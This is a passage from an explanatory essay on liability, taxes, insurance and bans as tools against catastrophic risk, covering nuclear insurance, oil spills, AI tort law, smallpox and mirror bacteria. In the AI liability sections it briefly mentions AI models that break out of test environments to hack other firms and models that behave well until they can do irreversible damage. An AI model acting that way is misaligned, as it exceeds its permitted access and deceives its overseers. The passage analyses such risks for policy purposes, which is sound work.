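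Such firms also will not choose to insure themselves fully. Shavell points out that if someone with $30,000 in assets might cause $100,000 of harm, 70 percent of their premium for full coverage would go toward losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. For the firm in the example, the share is 99.9 percent.

Governments can require firms to carry insurance, so that firms pay for the risk they create through their premiums. But this improves care only if insurers can see how careful each firm is. If they can't, Shavell's model predicts that a fully insured firm will take less care than one with its own assets at stake. Even with compulsory insurance, a $10 trillion loss would be more than any group of insurers could pay.

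Another option is to require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this may shut out firms that ought to operate. Suppose a plant could do several million dollars of damage but the expected harm is only $100,000. A firm willing to pay $100,000 for the right to run the plant might not have $2 million in assets.

Liability also works only if someone survives to sue and a court can enforce the judgment. If a pandemic killed 15 percent of the world's population, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, courts might reopen eventually, but the responsible company's assets could be worth very little by then. Liability gives a company no incentive to prevent a disaster that would leave no one able to collect damages.

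### Nuclear power's layers of insurance

American nuclear law deals with the problem by making the whole industry pay. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the liability of reactor owners and set up a system to pay victims. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current sums for an accident at one reactor:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
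|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The site's insurers | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million for each | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, 5 percent more | About $750 million |
| Anything further | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

The total comes to about $16.3 billion. After a severe release, owners must also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. Victims might still have to wait for payment, because each owner pays the pool at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, and collecting everything would take more than six years.

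The system has never had to cover a large claim. The insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, and no accident has ever required money from the pool.

The pool is much better at compensating victims than at deterring the company at fault. If an accident exhausted every layer, a company with one reactor would pay about $166 million into the pool, roughly 1 percent of the total, and its competitors would pay nearly all the rest. The pool does give those competitors a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. The company at fault would also lose its reactor, which may deter it more than any lawsuit.

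Critics object that the cap is a subsidy, because owners do not insure against the worst accidents they could cause. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely those accidents are. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the subsidy was probably less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant. Grist quotes a much higher estimate by the federal Energy Information Administration, about $30 million per reactor per year in 1991 dollars. For comparison, private insurance for a site with one reactor costs about $1.1 million a year.

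Liability under the Price-Anderson Act rises with severity only up to $16.3 billion, although a graduated regime should be strictest for the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while the limit for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion. The act's defenders do have a point that ordinary lawsuits might pay victims less, and later, since a bankrupt utility could not compensate them.

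### Taxing the part that nobody could pay

The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 killed 11 workers and caused tens of billions of dollars of damage. American law capped an operator's liability for damages at $75 million unless the operator had been grossly negligent or worse. BP could afford to pay far more and did, but a smaller company could not have.

In *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011) proposed replacing the liability cap with a two-tier system. The company that owns the lease would be strictly liable for all direct damage up to its financial capacity. To drill in deep water, it would have to show that it could pay for a spill as bad as BP's, which they suggested might mean $20 billion in assets, insurance and commitments from partners. It would also pay a tax equal to the expected harm beyond that capacity.

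On paper, the tax fixes the earlier example completely. The firm can pay $10 billion of a possible $10 trillion, so the tax would be:

($10 trillion − $10 billion) / 10,000 = $999 million a year

Together with the expected payment of $1 million, this equals the full expected harm of $1 billion. The firm pays while it is still solvent, and payment does not depend on courts still functioning after a catastrophe.

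Setting this tax correctly requires knowing that the risk is 1 in 10,000. If it is really 1 in 1,000, the tax should be about $10 billion a year, which would take the firm's entire value. If it is 1 in 100,000, the tax should be about $100 million. Viscusi and Zeckhauser acknowledge that such judgments are hard for fat-tailed risks, so they rely on liability for most of the deterrence and use the tax only for the remainder.

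This division may be sensible for oil spills, because $20 billion covers most of what could go wrong, but in the example the remainder is 99.9 percent of the risk. The tax also has to fall when the firm becomes safer. Otherwise, the firm's $100 million safety programme still saves it only $500,000. Officials would therefore have to judge the firm's precautions in detail. Viscusi and Zeckhauser doubt that officials can do this for deepwater drilling, partly because government salaries are too low to attract the right engineers.

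### Charging for the near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes that when a smaller accident reveals that a developer had risked such a disaster, courts add punitive damages to cover the larger harm that might have occurred.

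This resembles Shavell's multiplier for injurers who escape. A developer that destroys the economy escapes paying just as surely as a polluter nobody can trace, so the accidents for which it can pay have to carry the whole bill. If the uncollectable risk is worth $1 billion a year, the award should be:

award = $1 billion / number of revealing accidents per year

The next table applies this to the firm worth $10 billion. It ignores the ordinary compensation that the firm would also owe.

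| Revealing accidents | Award needed | Firm can pay | Share of the risk it faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| Every 10 years | $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| Every 100 years | $100 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| Every 1,000 years | $1 trillion | $10 billion | 1% |

The proposal therefore restores full deterrence only if such accidents happen at least about once every ten years. Even then, an award of $10 billion would take everything the firm owned and leave nothing for the people hurt in the smaller accident. Insurance would allow firms to cover rarer accidents. A firm with $90 billion of cover and $10 billion of its own could pay the award for an accident that happened once a century. But as Shavell notes, American law sometimes forbids insurance against punitive damages.

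The main limitation, which Weil concedes, is that his framework would not work very well if decision-makers expect warning accidents to be rare. He isn't sure that any politically viable policy would do much about risks that rarely produce such accidents. Whether AI is one of these risks depends on how it fails. There would be plenty of warning if a model often made small, unauthorized intrusions into other companies' computers, but none if it behaved well until it could do irreversible damage.

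Firms might also prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the risk of catastrophe. In the example, the firm could save up to $1 billion a year by preventing the small accidents alone, even if the chance of a $10 trillion disaster stayed the same. In the discussion under his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil replies that the damages formula should give heavy weight to how closely the two risks move together. An accident would lead to a large award only if the measures that prevent it would also make the catastrophe less likely. This is right in principle, but a jury would have to estimate how a safety measure would have changed the chance of something that has never happened.

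Viscusi and Zeckhauser reject punitive damages for oil spills partly because they worry that jurors would look at the size of the harm rather than at whether the company had sensibly balanced risk and cost. Their other reason is that everyone notices a large spill and can identify its source. That does not address Weil's concern, which is harm that is visible but for which damages cannot be collected.

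### AI liability in late 2026

American law has no special liability rule for AI catastrophes. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies two gaps. Victims generally have to prove negligence, and the law greatly limits punitive damages. A court could close the first gap by treating frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares such development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where people must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful.

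Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In its November announcement, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Victims of such a break-in may have trouble suing under ordinary negligence law, since no person chose to attack them and they would have to show what the developer should have done differently. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

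Campaigners want states to go further. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which works on risks from advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or "absence of human control". A developer that released its model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by anyone's modified version. The bill would also void contracts that make other firms cover a frontier developer's liability, so a developer could not shift it to a small customer with too few assets to pay damages.

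A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute would apply product liability, the law of defective goods, by treating the developer as the manufacturer. It would direct courts to consider the developer's testing, its safety protocols and whether people could control the model. Developers, distributors and deployers could all be liable for the same harm. Viscusi and Zeckhauser prefer to hold one company responsible and let it settle with its partners by contract, which gives that company a reason to oversee everything. Their approach suits an oil well better than an open-weight model, because the model's developer may never learn who is using it.

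Congress has also considered changes in both directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would set federal product liability standards for AI systems, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead give developers a conditional shield from lawsuits if they disclosed how they had trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered developers a defence against some injury claims if a licensed private body had certified their models.

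*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) distinguishes among ordinary lawsuits, immunity in return for good governance, and no-fault funds that pay victims quickly. Immunity weakens deterrence a great deal for a $50 million accident but very little for a $10 trillion disaster, which the developer could never have paid for. Legislators who want to trade immunity for audits and disclosure should therefore offer it only for harms too large for developers to pay for, and make the audits strict enough to replace the lost incentive.

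Insurers have been cautious about covering AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms for the industry. Some specialist cover is available, and in 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began insuring businesses against errors by their AI tools through a start-up called Armilla. Ordinary American policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but only because the Price-Anderson pool covers them, and there is no similar pool for AI.

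In a February talk described in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil proposed compulsory insurance, with requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Someone would have to measure those capabilities, so this approach would have the same problems as capability thresholds. If insurers would not offer enough cover, the requirement would work as a ban.

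Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be the main tool because it deals directly with the central problem. He was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan adds that the fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, which society relies heavily on them to discover.

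The objection is strongest under negligence, where a company's own safety research may show that it knew of a danger and did too little. When Anthropic disclosed that it had turned off its biological classifiers by mistake, it also gave future plaintiffs evidence they could use. Strict liability reduces the problem because victims don't need to prove fault. Weil's punitive damages would bring the problem back, because a court would need evidence of how large a risk the developer had taken, and most of that evidence would be in the developer's files.

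### How far up the range liability reaches

Liability can govern harms that a company and its insurers could pay for, provided victims can trace the cause. For a large firm, that covers accidents costing from a few thousand dollars to perhaps tens of billions. The share of total risk this includes depends on how heavy the tail is. Suppose the costs of a firm's accidents follow a power law with tail exponent α between $1 million and $10 trillion, and the firm is worth $10 billion. It would expect to pay for about 99 percent of the harm if α is 1.5, 63 percent if α is 1, and only 6 percent if α is 0.5.

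Within that range, strict liability is a good substitute for detailed rules and can make the lower tiers of a tiered regime much lighter. A regulator does not need to specify every valve in a plant if its owner would pay for any explosion. Above that range, Shavell's model implies that prevention has to rely almost entirely on safety standards. Weil's proposal would extend the range if warning accidents are common, and a tax would extend it if officials can estimate the risk, but neither helps with a rare disaster whose probability nobody knows.

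Liability at any level of harm also fails to deter the apocalyptic residual, the people who would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. The criminal penalties that Shavell suggests for people with too little money to fear a lawsuit fail to deter this group as well.

But an attacker of this kind may depend on a company that has something to lose. Shavell recommends extending liability to solvent parties who have some control over the person who causes the harm. A DNA supplier that had to pay for the consequences of a careless sale would check its customers more thoroughly, and an AI developer would have more reason to block dangerous requests. This can stop only attackers who need such a company's help, and the company will still judge the risk by how much of its own money it could lose, not by how many people could die.

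## Hard limits at the top of a graduated regime

Damages and taxes put a price on dangerous activity and let companies decide how much of it to do. A regulator can instead cap the amount, even at zero. A cap or ban is a hard limit if no payment or precaution can lift it. A proportionate regime can end in a ban if harm rises steeply enough, even though the ban means refusing the most careful applicants.

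### Charges and ceilings

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares regulation by price with regulation by quantity. If the regulator has perfect knowledge, the two are equivalent, because for every ceiling there is a charge that leads firms to the same result. The choice matters when the regulator has to guess what precautions cost and cannot revise the policy for some time.

Let q be the amount of something good, such as the pollution a factory avoids. Avoiding it costs C(q) and brings benefits of B(q). The advantage of a charge over a fixed quantity is then approximately:

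Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, the cost of avoiding one more unit. C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises as the factory avoids more. B″ is the rate at which the benefit of avoiding one more unit changes, which is negative because avoiding the first units does the most good. A charge is better if Δ is positive, and a ceiling if Δ is negative.

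Suppose a factory discharges a toxic chemical into a lake. At the regulator's target, avoiding one more kilogram is expected to cost $100 and would prevent $100 of damage. The true cost is equally likely to be $80 or $120, so its variance, σ², is 20², or 400. Each further kilogram costs $1 more to avoid than the last, so the slope of marginal cost, C″, is 1.

| Rise in damage per kilogram for each extra kilogram discharged | B″ | Δ | Better choice |
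|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | −0.25 | $150 | Charge |
| $1 | −1 | 0 | Either |
| $5 | −5 | −$800 | Ceiling |

If the factory pays $100 per kilogram and its costs turn out high, it will discharge 20 kilograms more than the regulator wanted and save $2,200. In the first row, the extra discharge does only $2,050 of damage, so society gains from the flexibility. In the last row, the lake is close to the point where its fish die, and the same 20 kilograms, which a ceiling would prevent, do $3,000 of damage.

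Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price would attract the cheapest suppliers, but too few planes might turn up, so it is better to order airlines to send them.

Uncertainty about benefits does not appear in the formula, because it harms both methods equally as long as it is unrelated to costs. This limits the formula's use for catastrophic risks, where most of the uncertainty is about the damage. The formula is also a local approximation that holds when uncertainty about costs is small, so it cannot represent a fat tail or a sudden collapse. More generally, Δ can become hugely negative in several ways but hugely positive only in rare circumstances. Weitzman concludes that a price can be a disastrous choice far more often than a quantity can.

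The model leaves out politics, law and enforcement. It also assumes that firms respond to prices, but judgment-proof firms respond only weakly and the apocalyptic residual doesn't respond at all. Weitzman mentions in a note that a pass-or-fail check is sometimes much cheaper than measuring an exact amount, which favours fixed limits. For example, an inspector who finds smallpox virus in an unauthorized laboratory doesn't need to know how much there is.

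Charges work better when many firms have independent costs, because one firm's overshoot tends to offset another's restraint. But if one laboratory releases a self-spreading pathogen, care at other laboratories cannot offset the release.

### From a ceiling to a ban

The formula compares two ways of reaching a target but does not imply that the target should be zero. The draft SAFE AI Act, for example, would cap AI capability growth at levels above zero. Weitzman assumes that at some point further avoidance costs more than it is worth. A ban is proportionate if no such point exists, because even a single instance of the activity does more expected harm than good.

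Suppose an experiment is worth $1 billion, but an escape would kill 1 billion people. At the $6 million per death used in the nuclear accident data, the loss would be $6 quadrillion, so the experiment is worth doing only if the chance of an escape is below 1 in 6 million. Showing this from experience alone would take about 18 million such experiments without an escape. A regulator who weighed costs and benefits would therefore refuse every application. A ban would have the same result with less paperwork and lobbying.

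The result depends heavily on the benefit. If the experiment were expected to save 10 million lives, the break-even chance of escape would be 1 in 100. Few real experiments have an expected benefit close to that, but a ban on a whole field might prevent that many lives from being saved.

### Sunstein's principle and its critics

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) argues in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that precautions against worst-case scenarios make sense when catastrophic outcomes are possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay without justification when the costs of a precaution are immediate and the benefits are distant. And sometimes the problem is uncertainty rather than risk, meaning that nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

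The first two reasons depend on human error, and a planner who made neither mistake could rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Uncertainty is a deeper problem because planners cannot calculate expected value without probabilities. Comparing the worst cases is one of the few methods left to them.

Sunstein had earlier made the best-known objection to stronger principles of this kind. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he called the strong form "literally paralyzing" because it would forbid anything that might cause harm, including inaction and regulation itself. The same objection applies to the rule against risks of ruin and to preventive control, which could itself end in tyranny.

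The American ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research has drawn a milder version of this objection. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that he would rather invest in facilities and training than risk "prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness". If the next pandemic came from nature, a country that had stopped such research might be slower to respond.

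This objection is serious for broad bans but weak for narrow ones, because giving up one organism that nobody needs carries hardly any risk. Sunstein's principle works best when the precaution's own worst case is mild.

### The ban on biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological weapons in war, but governments did not ban the weapons themselves until the 1970s. Japan used them in China during the Second World War, and several other countries built up programmes. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive programme after a review with contributions from scientists such as the biologist Matthew Meselson. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. More than 180 countries have joined.

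States that renounced biological weapons gave up little of military value. These weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. The United States also had nuclear weapons, and its officials saw that cheap biological weapons would mainly help poorer enemies.

The Biological Weapons Convention does little to check compliance. It allows work with any microbe for peaceful purposes, so the same tank of bacteria can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has no inspectors and no schedules of controlled substances. Members are supposed to submit yearly declarations, but many do not. They can complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any action. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

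The Soviet Union helped to found the treaty, then secretly broke it on an industrial scale for most of its first two decades. Its programme expanded to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin of Russia did not admit that the military was responsible until 1992.

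The convention has still made biological weapons disreputable, and no country openly claims to have them. Their limited military value may explain much of that restraint. The convention's own effect is hard to measure because nobody knows how many countries would have built the weapons without it.

### Two laboratories for smallpox

The danger of smallpox was known from experience, since the disease killed about three in ten of the people it infected. Eradication ended its natural spread, and after the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977, laboratory collections were the only known source of the virus. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at Birmingham's medical school, caught smallpox, almost certainly from a laboratory in her building, and died.

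WHO had already begun asking laboratories to destroy their smallpox samples or hand them over. By the mid-1980s only two official collections remained, one at the CDC in Atlanta and one in the Soviet Union. The Soviet collection is now at the Vector institute in Siberia. Dozens of other laboratories gave up work on smallpox, which had been eradicated. Vaccine makers were unaffected because the vaccine uses a milder related virus. The two authorized sites still test drugs and diagnostics, and a WHO committee reviews their research.

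WHO teams regularly inspect the two authorized smallpox repositories, but WHO relies on declarations for the rest of the world. In 2014, workers clearing a storeroom at the NIH in Maryland found forgotten vials from the 1950s, and tests found live smallpox virus in two of them. The US government had overlooked the vials for about 30 years, and a government deliberately hiding stocks could conceal far more. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons programme, said the programme had made smallpox into a weapon while the Soviet Union was one of the two authorized hosts.

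DNA synthesis weakens confinement as well. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they had ordered. The limit on smallpox now depends partly on DNA suppliers, as well as on the two laboratories that store the virus. The U.S. government's July 2026 policy addresses part of this problem by denying federal funding for work that would recreate an eradicated agent.

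### Mirror life before anyone has made it

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Natural organisms build their DNA and proteins almost entirely from one form of each component. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could threaten much of life on Earth (the number of scientists is from CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*).

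Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. Natural predators might not attack it either. According to a presentation published by the US National Academies, mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in many species, and countermeasures are feasible but probably could not prevent widespread harm. A hazard like this could have a very fat tail, because it would spread by itself and nobody could recall it.

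Several of the people who raised the alarm about mirror life had worked towards creating it before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, and the group does not believe that anyone is now pursuing mirror bacteria. The warning also came early. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that mirror life is not yet feasible, and that some scientists think creating it would take more than ten years and a great deal of money.

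The scientists want research on mirror molecules to continue because these could make useful drugs, but they see little benefit in a living mirror organism. The synthetic biologist John Glass said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating one is a very bad idea. However, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) also reports that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect.

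One difficulty is deciding where to set the limit, because research on mirror molecules could gradually supply most of what a mirror bacterium would need. An early limit leaves a wide safety margin but rules out useful chemistry. Setting it later would allow most of that chemistry but leave many laboratories close to being able to make the organism. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes a debate in *Nature* that September, including a commentary by the biochemist Ting Zhu on whether research in mirror-image molecular biology should stop. The National Academies held a workshop on how to govern the milestones leading to a mirror bacterium.

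In late 2026 the limit rests mainly on promises and funding decisions. Ecoticias reports that a UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy will not fund work aimed at mirror organisms. The US government refuses to fund their creation. But according to 虎嗅网, no government had outlawed the research as of September, and scientists disagreed about whether it should be banned now. An August RAND study, summarized in Society Speaks' *Mirror Biology Research* (2026), found no concerted effort to govern the field.

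More formal rules may follow. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment suggested that efforts to prevent mirror life start with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders. It has since convened an international group to recommend preventive measures. NTI's *Risky Business* suggests that funders require risk assessments and that international bodies put the norm in writing.

American enforcement relies largely on scientists' own declarations. Scientists must stop work immediately and notify officials within 24 hours if their research may belong in the banned category. The policy also makes compliance material to federal payments, so a false statement could bring a fraud claim. It does not generally forbid purely computational work, including the design of new organisms.

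The limit is also less absolute than it sounds. Under a footnote, officials must weigh the harm research could do to society against any benefit to medicine. This leaves some room to argue about whether to allow work on an ordinary virus, but very little when the work involves a mirror bacterium.

Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. A reliable test would help inspectors who already had a suspicious sample. It would be less useful for finding a secret project, and if it first detected the organism in the wild, the ban would already have failed.

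### What makes a narrow ban workable

A ban is easiest to sustain if people see the danger in advance, few of them can cause it, and the ban gives up little benefit. At present, mirror life meets all three conditions. Smallpox met the last two once vaccination had removed it from nature. Biological weapons clearly met only the last, since several countries already had programmes and many more could start one.

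When nobody is checking, compliance probably depends most on the banned technology offering little benefit. Most countries could keep their promise not to make biological weapons while giving up almost nothing, but the Soviet leadership apparently thought the weapons were worth having and broke its promise. Having few capable actors matters more for inspection, since WHO can visit two smallpox laboratories but could not visit every freezer in the world.

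Early warning helps because nobody yet has much invested in the technology. A few biologists could drop their plans for mirror life after reading the evidence, but the Soviet programme had factories, careers and generals behind it. This is a reason to ban mirror organisms soon, before the work becomes cheap and somebody builds a company on it. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) records that participants at a 2026 meeting discussed when to govern a technology whose risks are serious in theory but distant in practice. Acting early may mean drawing the line in the wrong place. But a mistaken ban on the finished organism would do little harm, and governments could lift it if the danger proved imaginary.

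### A hazard nobody has identified

None of these conditions holds for Bostrom's hypothetical bomb made of glass, metal and a battery. The danger comes as a surprise, anyone can cause it, and the ingredients are too useful to give up. A hazard discovered only when somebody triggers it is worse still, because lawmakers cannot know beforehand which activity to ban.

They could ban a whole class of experiments instead. Suppose one experiment in 10,000 would kill 1.2 billion people, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, and nobody can tell which. At $6 million per death, each experiment carries an expected loss of $720 billion, and a proportionate regime would forbid them all, including the 9,999 in every 10,000 that are harmless. If the chance is 1 in 10 billion, the expected loss is $720,000, and most valuable experiments should go ahead. With no way to tell which probability is closer to the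 truth, regulators can't use proportionality to decide whether to ban the class.

Natural events sometimes provide evidence about whether an experiment is safe. Physicists defended particle colliders partly by arguing that cosmic rays have struck the Moon with at least as much energy for billions of years without destroying it. Regulators could demand stronger evidence of safety for experiments that create conditions or substances not known to occur in nature. This rule would help with some exotic physics, but it would also cover a great deal of ordinary chemistry, which often produces substances that never existed before.

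Starting small, as the Asilomar biologists did, helps if the harm is proportionate to the size of the experiment. If the first living cell or the first chain reaction is enough to cause the full harm, neither starting small nor universal surveillance would help.

### When enforcement becomes surveillance

A ban on one activity normally requires officials to watch only those who could carry it out. Bostrom describes how enforcing a ban could lead to general surveillance, in which officials watch everyone because anyone might carry out the banned activity. In what he calls the optimistic scenario of his glass bomb story, the government first closes university physics departments and runs security checks on the staff. When the secret gets out anyway, the government confiscates glass and batteries. To find what people have hidden, it pays informants, raids homes, monitors people's digital lives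 continuously and executes offenders on the spot.

Officials in the story watch more people because watching a few no longer reveals the forbidden activity, not because they set out to build a surveillance state. Watching a few stops working when the activity no longer leaves traces outside the room, such as an order for a rare material, a large building or a specialized team.

Making a mirror bacterium today would take years of expensive work, so officials could look for attempts by examining grants, purchases and a small number of laboratories. If a common machine could do most of the work, they would have to license every owner and inspect how each one used it, which would still be an ordinary licensing regime, though a large one. If people could do the work at home with common supplies, officials could detect it only by searching homes or monitoring people constantly.

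Governments can delay that point by restricting the tools that make the forbidden work easy, such as DNA synthesis machines. The Carnegie Endowment has raised national or international regulation of key enabling technologies as a possible later step in governing mirror life, though it thinks the idea needs more discussion. Such controls would burden some legitimate research, but officials would have far fewer people to watch.

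## Countries that opt out, and the case for a global authority

A government can license DNA synthesis machines only on its own territory. If a neighbouring country lets anyone buy them, an attacker can make a pathogen there and release it, and the disease will spread to countries with far stricter laws. When a single release could kill billions of people, one country with lax laws can put all the others at risk, despite their precautions.

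Bostrom concludes that in such a case it would be "unacceptable" for even one state to lack the means to prevent malicious use almost perfectly. He compares a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. The refusing state might govern admirably in other respects, but it would put the rest of the world at far greater risk than pirates do.

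### How small failure rates add up

Suppose each of 190 states has a 99.9 percent chance of preventing a disaster over a decade, and that their failures are independent. The chance that all of them succeed is:

0.999¹⁹⁰ ≈ 0.83

That leaves a 17 percent chance of disaster, even though each state almost always succeeds. The table shows how the result changes with the number of states and their failure rates.

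| States that could fail | Chance that none does |
|---|---|
| 190, each with a 0.1 percent risk | 83% |
| 190, each with a 0.005 percent risk | 99% |
| 189 with a 0.005 percent risk and one with a 10 percent risk | 89% |
| 20, each with a 0.1 percent risk | 98% |

For a 99 percent chance of a decade without disaster, each state would have to keep its own risk to about 1 in 20,000. A single careless state would then account for nearly all the remaining risk. The calculation also supports keeping dangerous tools scarce, because if only 20 states have the people and equipment to cause the disaster, ordinary competence in those states would provide most of the needed safety.

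Real failures would not be independent across countries. If every country used the same flawed screening software, failures would tend to happen together, and for a given failure rate per state, a decade without any failures would be more likely. But attackers can choose where to work, so they would look for the laxest state, and its failure rate would rise. For deliberate attacks, this probably matters more than the effect of shared flaws.

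One lax country does much less damage when the harm builds up from many small contributions. A country that emits 1 percent of a pollutant causes roughly 1 percent of the damage, and other countries can still prevent the rest.

### When the state is the danger

Licensing assumes a government that wants to prevent the harm. In Bostrom's first-strike scenario, submarines are easy to track, so governments themselves have reason to launch a nuclear attack first. The scenario may not be far-fetched. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who said that for part of the Cold War the United States could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were. Bostrom adds that better sensors, drones and AI now threaten nuclear deterrence, especially for countries with small arsenals.

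States can also take reckless risks because they are racing each other. Bostrom imagines that in the 1940s careful calculations had shown a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would settle the matter. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead with the test for fear that Hitler would not wait.

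Bostrom sees the same danger in a race to build superintelligent machines. Suppose two countries each have an AI system with a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A year of safety work would cut that risk to 1 percent, but whoever launches first wins. If each country believes the other is about to launch a system with a 10 percent risk, launching now looks safer than waiting, even though both would be better off if both waited.

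Domestic licensing doesn't help with a race between states, because the government that issues the licences also wants to win. Watching citizens more closely wouldn't help either. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their populations, so stronger domestic control might make such conflicts worse. Only an arrangement between states, or an authority above them, can address a race.

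### Nuclear safeguards

Several existing arrangements bind states without a world government. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members other than the five recognized nuclear powers promise not to make nuclear weapons and agree to declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the declarations with the actual stock, using seals, cameras and samples. The checks are stricter for material that is easier to turn into a bomb. The agency aims to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb within a month if it is separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, within three months if it is plutonium in spent fuel, and within a year if it is low-enriched uranium.

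The IAEA cannot punish anyone, but it can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. Trager, Harack and colleagues note in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that referrals have sometimes led to military action by member states, though such action is contentious and slow. The agency referred Iran in 2006, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Bostrom partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation. But after the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency has since gained wider access to undeclared sites, though only in countries that agree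 to it. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb three years later.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. It sorts the chemicals into groups, each with its own timetable of freezes, cuts and a final phase-out. Richer countries had to stop producing CFCs for most uses by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. Richer members pay into a fund that helps factories in poorer ones switch to substitutes.

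Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the protocol. A country that stayed out could keep making CFCs, but it would lose most of its customers and suppliers as others joined. Trager and colleagues also mention that American companies, which already faced rules at home, are thought to have backed the treaty partly because it would impose similar rules on foreign competitors.

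Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. In 2018, however, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there cracked down. The ozone layer recovers over decades, so a few years of illegal production did limited harm.

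The negotiators were also lucky that industry could develop affordable substitutes. Bostrom imagines a world in which CFCs, which are also potent greenhouse gases, had been useful to industry on a far larger scale and had damaged the climate only after a long delay. Phasing them out would then have cost much more and might have started too late.

### Gray and black lists

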